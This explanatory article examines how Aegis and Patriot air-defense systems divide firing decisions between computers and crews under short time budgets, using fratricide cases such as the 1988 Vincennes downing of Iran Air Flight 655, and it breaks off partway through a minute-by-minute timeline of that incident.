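# Human approval in air and missile defense when time is short

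## What must be decided before an air defense fires, and how much time is there?

Air and missile defense means finding hostile aircraft and missiles in flight and destroying them before they reach their targets. The US Navy does this from cruisers and destroyers with Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles. The US Army does it from the ground with Patriot, whose launchers travel by truck. Crews can set either system to fire automatically, without a person approving each shot. Both systems have also shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American warplane.

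The problem behind these accidents is that a radar shows an approaching object but not whose it is or what its pilot intends. The defender has to work that out before the object gets close enough to do harm, and may not have time to be certain.

### From the first echo to the last chance to stop

An engagement runs from the decision to fire a weapon at a particular target to the intercept. *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a report for the US Congress, describes the steps that must come before an engagement. (Fratricide is the military term for killing one's own or allied forces by mistake.) All of these steps together may take only a few seconds.

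The process starts with detection, when the radar picks up an echo. A person adds little at this stage except knowledge of where to look and what to expect, such as that enemy fighters have moved to a nearby airfield or that an airliner is due. The computer then combines successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, altitude and labels. An operator can watch for false tracks, which radar interference sometimes produces, and for breaks in real ones. If an aircraft flies behind a mountain and the computer starts a new track when it reappears, the new track doesn't show which airfield the aircraft came from.

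The next two steps, classification and identification, are easy to confuse. Classification means deciding what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. A system can get one right and the other wrong. The Vincennes's crew correctly classified Flight 655 as an aircraft but identified it as hostile. In 2003, Patriot's software misclassified the British Tornado as a missile.

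People have the most to offer at these steps. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an Army psychologist and gives the operator the job of applying outside information and context. An operator may know the airline timetable, have heard a pilot on the radio, or notice that an object is flying oddly for a missile. Software handles such ambiguity badly. Hawley calls it "brittle" because its rules work in the situations its designers had in mind but fail in unusual ones.

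A person then decides whether to fire, or the computer does if the crew has set the system that way. Even a track that is certainly hostile may be out of range or less urgent than another. The launch itself rarely causes problems, because modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them. An operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, but at short range the flight may last only a few seconds.

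In a 1993 study of past fratricide, the Office of Technology Assessment found that very few cases came from mechanical failure alone. In almost every case, people had deliberately fired at something they had misjudged. The office concluded that correct information at any one step would have prevented the fratricide. But the study was done before Patriot had shot down any aircraft in automatic operation.

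### What a radio reply proves

The most direct way to identify an aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), from the same congressional office, describes how it works. An interrogator mounted with the radar sends a pair of pulses toward the target. The gap between the pulses sets the "mode" of the query, with 5 microseconds for Mode II and 8 for Mode III. The transponder replies on a second frequency with two framing pulses and twelve slots between them. Each slot either holds a pulse or stays empty, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes.

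Mode II is a military transponder mode. Mode III is the same as the civilian Mode A, which airliners use to give air traffic controllers their flight's code, so both warplanes and airliners can answer it. Mode IV is military and encrypted. Its query carries up to 32 pulses of coded data, and the transponder ignores the query if that data fails a check. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Mode IV was the standard in 2003. The US government stopped generating keys for it in June 2020, according to the manufacturer RTX, and its successor, Mode 5, is also encrypted.

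The "foe" in the name is misleading, because a valid reply can prove that an aircraft is friendly but the lack of a reply proves very little. An enemy will not answer a Mode IV query, and neither will an airliner, which does not carry the equipment. A friendly crew may have a broken transponder without knowing it. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) report that the Tornado had such a fault in its Mode IV system, and that a reply would have kept Patriot from classifying the aircraft as a threat. A friendly crew may also have switched the transponder off. American pilots told the congressional researchers that they did this in Vietnam when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query would trigger the transponder and give them away.

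How strongly a missing reply suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. In an invented case with 98 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile ones, suppose one friendly aircraft in twenty has a dead transponder. About five friendly aircraft and both hostile ones will then fail to answer, so a silent aircraft is more likely to be friendly. Near an enemy airfield, where few friendly aircraft fly, a missing reply would be much stronger evidence of an enemy. The congressional office made this point about wars in which the United States controls the air, saying that a missing reply there probably doesn't justify firing.

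### The time budget

All of this has to fit between two moments. The engagement window is the time between first detecting an object and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. Part of the window goes to the machinery, and people get the remainder:

time to decide = (detection range − latest firing range) ÷ closing speed − time to form a track − time to carry out an order

An airliner leaves a relatively long time to decide. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the Vincennes's radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles and that it approached at 5 to 6 miles a minute. At about 10 miles, the captain felt he could wait no longer. Covering those 37 miles would take between 6.2 and 7.4 minutes, and the recorded time from detection to the decision to fire was 7 minutes and 5 seconds.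 Subtracting half a minute for tracking and orders would still leave about six and a half minutes.

Seven minutes is an upper limit, however. General George Crist, who headed the responsible command, noted that the captain heard of a possible threat some four minutes before he decided, and put the actual time to decide at under a minute. The firing point was also partly a matter of judgment. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain wanted depth of fire and wanted to stay outside the range of the aircraft's weapons. The investigators put the range of Iran's Maverick missiles at up to 13 miles, but an F-14 fighter with plain bombs would have had to come within 2 miles. The latest firing range therefore depends on what the crew believes it is facing, and at this speed each mile closer gives the crew about 11 more seconds to decide.

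A sea-skimming missile is much worse, because it flies so low that the curve of the earth hides it. The distance at which a radar can first detect it is roughly

horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in meters

The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in air. With an antenna 20 meters above the water and a missile at 5 meters, the horizon is at 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014) gives a similar figure of about 30 km for missiles at 5 to 10 meters.

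Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 3 km away, so that debris does not hit it, and that its interceptor averages 0.7 km per second. The missile keeps approaching while the interceptor covers those 3 km, so the ship has to fire by the time the missile is 3 × (1 + missile speed ÷ interceptor speed) km away. This distance is the latest firing range. A faster missile leaves the defender less time because it crosses the distance sooner and the ship has to fire while it is farther away. The last row of the table subtracts 10 seconds for tracking and launch, the reaction time that Boord and Hoffman use in a textbook example in *Missile Defense Problem*.

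| | Subsonic missile (0.3 km/s) | Mach 3 missile (1 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 93 s | 28 s |
| Latest firing range | 4.3 km | 7.3 km |
| Engagement window | 79 s | 21 s |
| Left for deciding | 69 s | 11 s |

The inputs are round numbers, but the results look about right. Defencyclopedia gives a ship 60 to 120 seconds to react to a subsonic missile and 20 to 40 seconds for a supersonic one. Stars and Stripes' *Aegis defense system helped stop missile attack on USS Mason* describes a 2016 case off Yemen in which detecting, tracking and destroying a cruise missile took about 90 seconds.

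The third target is a short-range ballistic missile. Its speed changes along its arc, so its approach is easier to measure in seconds than in miles. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides for an MIT course, Bertuccelli (2004) estimates that Iraq's Al Samoud missile flies for 3 to 4 minutes. He allows 20 seconds for sensors to report the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. The time at which the interceptor must launch varies from shot to shot. Assuming it is 30 seconds before impact, a three-minute flight leaves 180 − 20 − 20 − 30 = 110 seconds for the crew.

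Even at Bertuccelli's slowest pace, 110 seconds is enough time to decide on one missile, but not on a salvo. The crew can get through one missile in that time if each decision takes a minute, or eleven if each takes ten seconds. Hawley holds that the "nuts and bolts" of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too quick for direct human participation. An operator may still have time to approve or reject a single shot, which is a smaller job than calculating the intercept, something nobody expects the operator to do. Hawley's argument is strongest when many missiles arrive together.

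The 110 seconds also depend on a prompt warning from outside. A ship relying on its own radar has less time. In a CBS television report from the Red Sea, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the USS Mason says that his crew could see a Houthi ballistic missile when it was one to two minutes away, and that he had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to make his own decision. Presumably the rest went to tracking the missile, working out where it was heading and leaving the interceptor time to fly.

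### What faster computers can and cannot buy

Computing power affects only the last two terms of the formula. In Boord and Hoffman's example, the radar detects a missile 56 km away that is flying at the speed of sound. The missile comes 3.43 km closer during the 10-second reaction time. A computer that reacted instantly would save only those 10 seconds, whereas detecting the missile 20 km farther out would add 58 seconds.

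The difference is even larger for the Mach 3 sea-skimmer. Even with instant electronics, the crew would have at most 21 seconds. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters would extend the horizon to about 235 km, a distance the missile would take nearly four minutes to cover. The ship might not be able to fire until the missile crossed the ship's own horizon, but the crew could identify it and decide what to do in the meantime.

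Long-range radar is one of the main advantages of Aegis, and Crowe stressed the extra time it gives operators to gather data and think. It helps less near shore because no radar can track an aircraft that is still on the runway, and in 1988 the runway was less than 50 miles away. Crowe conceded that on that day the system "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time."

Ousborne (1993) reaches a similar view from an engineering perspective in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*. He argues that automation is essential for cutting the time from detection to launch, but that no single improvement is enough, so he wants longer detection ranges and faster interceptors as well. Computer displays can also help people waste less of the available time, though they don't add any. Crowe wanted the large displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have saved the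 captain from relying on someone else's reading.

### Two ways to be wrong

A defender can mistakenly fire on a friend or a neutral, or fail to fire on an attacker. Without better information, guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

Whether firing does less expected harm than holding fire depends on the chance that a track is hostile (p), the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft (F), and the harm from an attack that gets through (H). The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from firing and p × H from holding fire, so firing does less when p is greater than F ÷ (F + H). Bertuccelli suggests fewer than 10 deaths for a friendly aircraft and possibly thousands for a missile that gets through. With 10 and 1,000 deaths, the threshold is about 1 percent. A crew that followed this literally would fire on tracks that were almost certainly harmless, which is a reason to distrust the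 inputs. Flight 655 carried about 290 people, and most missiles that get through kill fewer than 1,000.

The calculation also leaves out a third option, which is to wait and look again. A crew that is unsure and has minutes to decide can call the aircraft on the radio, repeat the IFF query or see whether the aircraft turns. A short window does harm mainly by preventing these checks. With 11 seconds, the crew can do hardly any of them and has to choose based on what it already knows.

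Higher command makes much of the choice through the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a unit may use force. These rules also set what a unit should assume about an unidentified aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment compares two cases. Around an aircraft carrier in wartime, an approaching aircraft has to show that it is friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Over a wide area with several layers of defense, defenders assume that an unidentified aircraft might be friendly until they have evidence against it, because an intruder that gets past the first layer will meet the next. The assumptions differ because letting an enemy through does more harm near the carrier, while hitting a friend is equally harmful in both cases.

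The rules may also reserve the decision for someone else. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* notes that where identification is difficult, a regional control center may be the lowest level with authority to engage. Asking it for permission takes some of the available time. But units keep the right of self-defense under all such rules, so a crew that believes it is under attack can usually fire without asking.

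Crews' judgments about whether an aircraft is hostile can be unreliable. In training exercises, gunners were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them, although nobody had taught them to do this. In air defense exercises, the most identification errors came from crews with the shortest-range weapons, who cannot fire until a jet is very close.

American warships made both errors in the Persian Gulf in little more than a year. In May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage attacked the frigate USS Stark. According to the timeline on the naval history site Station HYPO, the crew was still trying to reach the pilot by radio while the first missile was on its way, and the ship was hit without having fired. Afterward American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules and were reminded that they did not have to take fire before responding. In July 1988 the Vincennes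 made the opposite error, firing when it should not have. Crowe counted the new rules as part of the setting in which the captain's decision had to be judged, though it would be too simple to say that the first disaster caused the second.

### Consent and veto

A person can control a shot by consent or by veto. Under consent, the system does not fire until someone agrees to that shot, and the person is said to be "in the loop." Under veto, the system fires unless someone stops it in time, and the person is "on the loop." Patriot's semi-automatic mode works by consent and its automatic mode by veto.

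An operator with the same information could reach the same decision under consent or veto. The two arrangements differ when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or lack of time. A system that needs the operator's consent then doesn't fire, which lets the attack through if the track is hostile, while a system that gives the operator only a veto does fire, which kills friendly forces if the track is a friend.

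When time is short, commanders are tempted to let the system fire unless someone vetoes the shot. If a Mach 3 missile leaves 11 seconds and firing requires consent, the ship's survival depends on someone being alert during those seconds. But under a veto rule, the crew has the same 11 seconds to notice that the track is wrong, work out why and stop the shot. They may also have time to abort the interceptor in flight, which lasts about 4 seconds in the sea-skimmer example.

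Some decisions can be made before a threat appears. Ousborne wanted operators to manage their weapons through doctrine set in advance, because he did not think they could react to such threats in real time. A captain setting doctrine can take an hour and consult advisers and a chart, but must decide which kinds of track the system may fire on before seeing the actual track.

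## How do Aegis and Patriot divide the firing decision between computer and crew?

Both Aegis and Patriot can fire without anyone approving the particular shot, but they differ in what people approve beforehand. An Aegis captain decides in advance how the system should treat certain kinds of track, and the crew enters those decisions into the computer as rules called doctrine statements. Patriot crews in 2003 instead chose among a handful of settings, and engineers had decided years earlier what the computer would do in each.

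### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement sets conditions (the "if") and a response (the "then"). *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) takes its list of possible conditions from a 1987 article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. They cover the track's position (range, bearing and altitude), movement (speed, course, whether it is approaching and how near it will pass), category (air, surface or underwater), assigned identity and reply to IFF queries. When a track meets the conditions, the computer carries out the response, which can include launching a missile.

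Here is an invented example:

*If a track is airborne, is approaching at more than 200 meters per second, is below 5,000 meters and within 30 km, has no friendly identity and has given no valid Mode IV reply, then engage it.*

The firing rule contains only speeds, distances and labels. A friendly jet returning with a failed transponder can meet all of its conditions, even though the captain who approved the rule was probably thinking of a cruise missile.

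Doctrine also has more routine uses. Defense Media Network describes filters that keep slow-flying seabirds from overloading the computer that maintains the tactical picture. The doctrine itself runs on a separate computer, Command and Decision. According to Montgomery, crews also use doctrine to concentrate the radar on sectors where they expect a threat.

The fullest public account of how a ship gets its doctrine is in *Army of None* by the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2018), who interviewed Captain Pete Galluch, commander of the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission, the region and the available intelligence, then recommends doctrine statements to the captain. Only the captain, or the tactical action officer on watch if the captain has delegated that power in writing,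 may activate them. Activation takes seconds once the crew has built and tested the statements.

The crew can activate doctrine statements one at a time or in packages. Galluch distinguishes doctrine for normal conditions, when there is time to examine each threat, from "saturation" doctrine for an attack too large for the operators to follow. He grouped his saturation statements so that one button would activate them all. He said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with all of his doctrine ready but none of it active.

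When the ship reaches its area, the crew runs the doctrine with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger it. This should catch a rule that would fire on a scheduled airliner. Scharre points out that the test can't show much about how the rule will behave in battle, because the traffic is peacetime traffic. The rules can also overlap, so a captain could approve each one and still not know what they will do together. Galluch's crew tested for overlaps, but some operators told Montgomery that they distrusted the system partly because they did not understand how the rules interact.

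### The four Aegis settings

Aegis has four settings for engagements. In Manual, people carry out each step against a track. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution (how to make the missile meet its target), and a person decides whether to fire. In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person still has to act before the missile launches. (SM presumably stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor.) Auto-Special is the only setting that removes that step. The computer fires at any track that meets the conditions, and the crew can only intervene.

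The three automated settings apply to individual doctrine statements, not to the whole ship. A captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles at the same time, so there may be no single answer to whether an Aegis ship is "on automatic". Which rule applies depends on how the track is labeled, so an aircraft that the computer takes for a cruise missile falls under the cruise missile rule and loses the protection the captain meant to give aircraft.

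Galluch's team demonstrated each setting for Scharre in a simulator. In manual, the crew launched a missile well under a minute after a new track appeared. Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, Scharre counted a handful of heartbeats before the missile launched. These times are best cases because the crew knew a target was coming.

Even so, they fit the time budgets worked out earlier fairly well. A subsonic sea-skimming missile leaves about 79 seconds, enough for a manual shot if the crew recognizes the threat quickly. A Mach 3 missile leaves 21 seconds, which is too short for a manual shot, risky for Semi-Auto, and comfortable only for Auto-Special.

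Galluch's main argument for automation, however, was the crew's workload rather than speed. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people might be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when several cruise missiles came in from different directions. He worried that such a crew could miss a missile it had plenty of time to shoot down. A ship may therefore need Auto-Special even when the crew would have time to approve firing at each missile if it came alone.

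### The key that disables the weapons

Aegis also has a physical control over firing, the Fire Inhibit Switch. No weapon on the ship can fire unless someone has inserted a key in this switch and turned it to the right, which changes a light from red to green. While the light is red or the key is out, the launchers get no voltage, whatever the software does. Crews also use the switch in this state to test their doctrine without risking a launch.

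In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer left the key at red until the simulated threat was on the screen, turned it to green for the shot, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Scharre had expected to see people sitting back, but found someone with a hand on the key. In another run, the crew let the computer fire a missile, then pressed a button to destroy it in flight.

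Montgomery, a Navy commander, describes the switch similarly, though she draws partly on Scharre. She argues that this "deliberate human break" turns Aegis from a system that fires unless stopped into one that needs permission to fire. That is right if the officer turns the key separately for each shot, as in the simulator. But the system can keep firing for as long as the key stays on green. In a saturation attack, which Auto-Special is meant for, the officer would presumably have to leave the key on green, and the computer could then fire at every track that fitted an active rule.

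A red key blocks necessary shots along with mistaken ones. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer sailing in the South China Sea with its key off and its doctrine set to require permission. By the time the crew has reported the incoming supersonic missiles and sounded the alarm, it has less than 5 seconds left, and the ship is hit. Because the case is fictional, it shows only that the danger is possible. Montgomery proposes making the automation trustworthy enough for crews to use it.

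### The close-in gun

Many warships carry a last defense against missiles that get past the interceptors. The American system is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. The report *Meaning-less Human Control* traces the gun's origin to 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles. The Navy accepted Phalanx at the end of the 1970s, and by 2017 its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a defense of such weapons by Deptula, a retired Air Force general, notes that Phalanx has protected ships automatically for decades.

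Suppose the gun can reach targets 2 km away. A subsonic missile covers that distance in under 7 seconds and a Mach 3 missile in 2. Nobody can sensibly judge a track in that time, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic. The crew can switch it off again but can't recall shells already fired, whereas an Aegis crew can still destroy its own interceptor after launch.

*Meaning-less Human Control* goes further and argues that at machine speed, even a required approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. This is wrong about the machinery, because a system that needs consent does not fire if time runs out. The claim is more plausible about the operator, who has only a few seconds to find something wrong with the finished recommendation on the screen.

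### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot crew works in a shelter called the engagement control station, away from the launchers. In Bertuccelli's outline, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. The display shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. If an IFF query doesn't identify a track, the crew can look up its flight history or ask an outside source such as an AWACS radar plane.

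In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement and waits for the crew's consent. Hawley considers this only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless the crew vetoes the engagement.

The U.S. Army's field manual FM 44-15-1 (1987) lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification. This choice could matter a good deal because, with automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a crew would still have to authorize every shot, but the computer would presumably have already identified the track as hostile.

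A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against long-range ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators gave approval, the computer ran most of the battle itself. Hawley finds that reasonable for a system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There would be few friendly objects to hit, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a great deal of risk.

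Patriot works much lower, among airliners, allied jets and radar clutter, where classification and identification mistakes are far more likely. The Safeguard story rests on one conversation that Hawley recalled decades later, but his criticism of the automatic mode doesn't depend on it. He also worked on studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984, and their findings supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode, but using it became normal practice after the 1991 Gulf War.

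His main complaint is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points," meaning places where an operator can influence the computer's engagement logic during an engagement. An Aegis captain worried about a particular air corridor can write a rule that excludes it or requires consent there. A Patriot crew with the same worry had little choice but to give up automatic mode or watch every track closely enough to stop a bad shot.

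"All or none" is a slight exaggeration, which Hawley concedes by writing "mostly." He mentions that batteries in 2003 were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so the Army had some way to treat missiles and aircraft differently. But, as with Aegis, this protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it correctly.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, stresses in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that both Patriot and Aegis can "revert quickly to human control." This ability only helps if someone has already noticed that a track looks wrong.

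### Launcher status as a second gate

A Patriot launcher must also be set to "ready" before it can fire, whatever mode the battery is in. After the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, as an extra safeguard, units left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to "standby," which prevents them from firing. Hawley thinks this was meant to give commanders a second look before any shot.

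In semi-automatic mode, returning a Patriot launcher to ready only prepares it, and someone still has to authorize the shot. In automatic mode, the first available launcher fires at once if the computer already has a target. In April 2003, a battalion officer gave the order "bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them, and a battery shot down an American F/A-18.

Turning the Aegis key to green while Auto-Special is active poses a similar danger, because it also releases a waiting shot. In Scharre's demonstration, though, the person turning the key was in the same room as the people who had just activated the doctrine. The officer who gave the order in 2003 was at battalion headquarters, and he either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode.

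### What newer accounts describe

Public accounts show more change in Patriot's procedures and training than in its engagement modes, which are the same two in the 1987 Army manual and Hawley's 2017 paper. By 2017 the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions and was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. Authority to fire Patriot had moved to the Air Force, so a battery may now need outside permission even when its equipment could fire without it.

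NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says that Aegis operators select a weapon and the computer then calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters. This resembles the settings that require consent, but NAVSEA also says that Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential. Montgomery wrote in 2019 that the Navy did not operate Aegis without a human in the process. None of these accounts gives the conditions that trigger an automatic shot today, and a software update could change those conditions without changing the name of any mode.

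### One aircraft in every mode

Suppose an allied jet with a dead transponder is returning from a raid. It descends as it flies straight toward the defenders at 250 meters per second, and the radar detects it at 60 km. After 120 seconds, it is 30 km away and below 5,000 meters, and it now meets all the conditions of the invented doctrine statement. For Patriot, suppose the software mistakes the jet for a missile at the same point.

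The interceptor averages 0.7 km per second, as before. A crew that feared an attack would want to hit the jet before it came within 10 km, so the crew would have to fire by the time the jet was 10 × (1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.7), or 13.6 km, away. The jet reaches that distance 186 seconds after detection. If an automatic launch takes 5 seconds, the missile leaves 125 seconds after detection, when the jet is 28.75 km away. The jet and missile close at 0.95 km per second and meet about 30 seconds later.

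| Setting | What produces a shot | What prevents a wrong one | Time limit after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis manual | The crew prepares the shot and fires | Nobody orders fire | The crew can keep checking until 186 s |
| Aegis Semi-Auto | The computer prepares part of the shot and a person fires | The person refuses | 186 s |
| Aegis Auto SM | The computer prepares more of the shot and a person fires | The person refuses | 186 s |
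| Aegis Auto-Special, key green | The track meets the conditions | Someone turns the key to red or labels the track friendly | About 120 s, then until 155 s to destroy the missile in flight |
| Phalanx automatic | The track comes within reach (2 km) and fits the gun's criteria | Someone switches the gun out of automatic | 232 s, with no recall afterward |
| Patriot semi-automatic | An operator authorizes the shot | The operator refuses | 186 s |
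| Patriot automatic, launchers ready | The computer labels the track a threat | An operator halts the engagement | About 120 s, then until 155 s to abort the missile |
| Patriot automatic, launchers on standby | Someone orders the launchers to ready | The commander leaves them on standby | Before the order; afterward only the missile's flight time |

In the modes that require consent, the crew has until 186 seconds to find out whose jet this is. The automatic modes fire when the track meets the conditions, which can be well before the last useful moment. In this case, the missile hits the jet at 155 seconds, half a minute before the consent deadline. A crew with a veto therefore has less time to decide, and the system fires unless they stop it.

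An Aegis captain can regain some of this time by writing a shorter range into the rule, whereas Patriot crews had no such range to adjust. If the rule applied only within 15 km, the jet would not meet it until 180 seconds. But the interceptor would then reach its target at about 10 km, leaving no time for a second shot if the target was an attacker.

Refusing to fire is harder than the table suggests. A crew that must consent can prevent a wrong shot by doing nothing, but a crew that believes the jet is attacking will want to fire. It needs a reason to doubt the label, such as a pilot's voice on the radio or a flight history that starts at a friendly airfield. In automatic mode, the crew needs that reason sooner and has to act on it to stop the shot.

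### Approving a rule, a mode or a shot

People can approve a rule, a mode or a single shot. A captain approves a rule months ahead, before any track exists. Someone who switches the system to automatic mode knows roughly what is happening that day, such as whether missiles are expected and whether friendly aircraft are flying. An operator who approves a single shot can look at the track but may have only seconds to decide.

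A US Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify which of these approvals is enough. Officials can therefore say that people control the weapon while meaning very different things. Hawley complains that in practice the department's requirement for "positive human control" could amount to little more than having someone at the console.

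Approving a rule means approving its use against every track that fits it, including kinds of track the rule's author never considered. The captain who approved the invented statement approved a shot at the returning jet without knowing it. A good author can foresee some of these cases, such as friendly aircraft returning with broken transponders, and a return corridor written into the rule would protect a jet that stayed inside it. But an attacker can exploit each exception, and no list of exceptions will be complete.

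How the decision is divided depends heavily on who wrote the computer's rules. Scharre argues that automation in Aegis reflects the captain's intent, while in Patriot it reflected the intent of designers and testers, which the operators might not fully understand. His account of Aegis may be flattering, since it comes mainly from the officer in charge of training its crews, but the difference in who writes the rules is real. An Aegis captain who sees a rule produce the wrong result in testing can rewrite it before the ship goes into action. In 2003 a Patriot lieutenant who distrusted the classification rules could not change them and may not have known what they were.

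*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) proposes automating still more of the decision by having the computer check and enforce the rules of engagement itself, with people limited to overrides, because missile defense leaves too little time for anything else. The case is strongest for targets that little else resembles, such as a long-range missile high above the atmosphere. It is weaker in crowded airspace, where the rules may depend on a pilot's intent, which a doctrine statement can only approximate from speed, heading and the lack of a reply.

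Rules can also prevent shots that a crew would take, because they apply the same conditions even during a gun battle. Scharre thinks well-written doctrine would have prevented the Vincennes from firing on Iran Air Flight 655, because the airliner was answering IFF queries and flying a commercial route. The crew fired even though this information was available to them.

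## Why did the crew of the USS Vincennes approve firing on an airliner in 1988?

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes's instruments correctly recorded Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing aircraft that stayed inside a civilian air corridor and answered IFF queries with a civilian code. But the crew told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. He turned the firing key, two missiles hit the airliner, and all 290 people on board died. People made the decision to fire, and several had to act before a missile could leave the ship.

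Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote after an inquiry of less than four weeks. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position second by second and many of the operators' button presses. General Crist and Admiral Crowe then added comments. The Pentagon published a censored copy that August. A fuller version, released later, restores some important passages.

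### A gunfight before takeoff

Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost eight years, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy escorted tankers. On the morning of 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw thirteen Iranian gunboats near merchant traffic. The Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At 06:15 Greenwich time (09:45 in Iran), the helicopter's crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away.

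The two ships sped toward the boats, and at 06:39 the crew of the Vincennes asked for permission to shoot. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, first asked whether the boats were leaving. The crew replied that the boats were approaching, and the Vincennes opened fire at 06:43. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared.

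The crew dealt with the airliner during the gunfight, which lasted until 07:03. At 06:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the deck heeled 32 degrees.

The crew had some reason to expect an F-14. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. The patrol began at 07:00 on 1 and 2 July, and Flight 655 took off at 06:47 on 3 July. American intelligence had also warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Airlines had ten flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, but Flight 655 was the only one before noon, and it left 27 minutes late. An aircraft taking off at 06:47 could plausibly have been an F-14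 or an airliner, and the crew needed evidence to tell them apart.

### Minute by minute

The middle column of this table comes from the ship's tapes. The right-hand column combines the tapes with radio recordings and testimony, so some of its times are estimates. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the instruments recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft, civilian code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
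| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft; track 4474 becomes track 4131 | The identification supervisor looks for the flight in the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The supervisor announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14; warnings begin on the civilian distress frequency |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The air-warfare adviser tells the task force that the ship will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" |
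| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 ft, still climbing | The captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, then 14 miles, 12,000 ft | The frigate USS Sides sends the last civilian-frequency warning; the adviser hears reports of descent |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,500 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:19 | 10 miles | The missile supervisor presses "firing authorize" |
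| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The first missile launches |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

A standing order required American ships in the Gulf to label every track that originated in Iran, including every airliner, as "assumed enemy," so the crew needed no evidence about this particular aircraft to apply the label.

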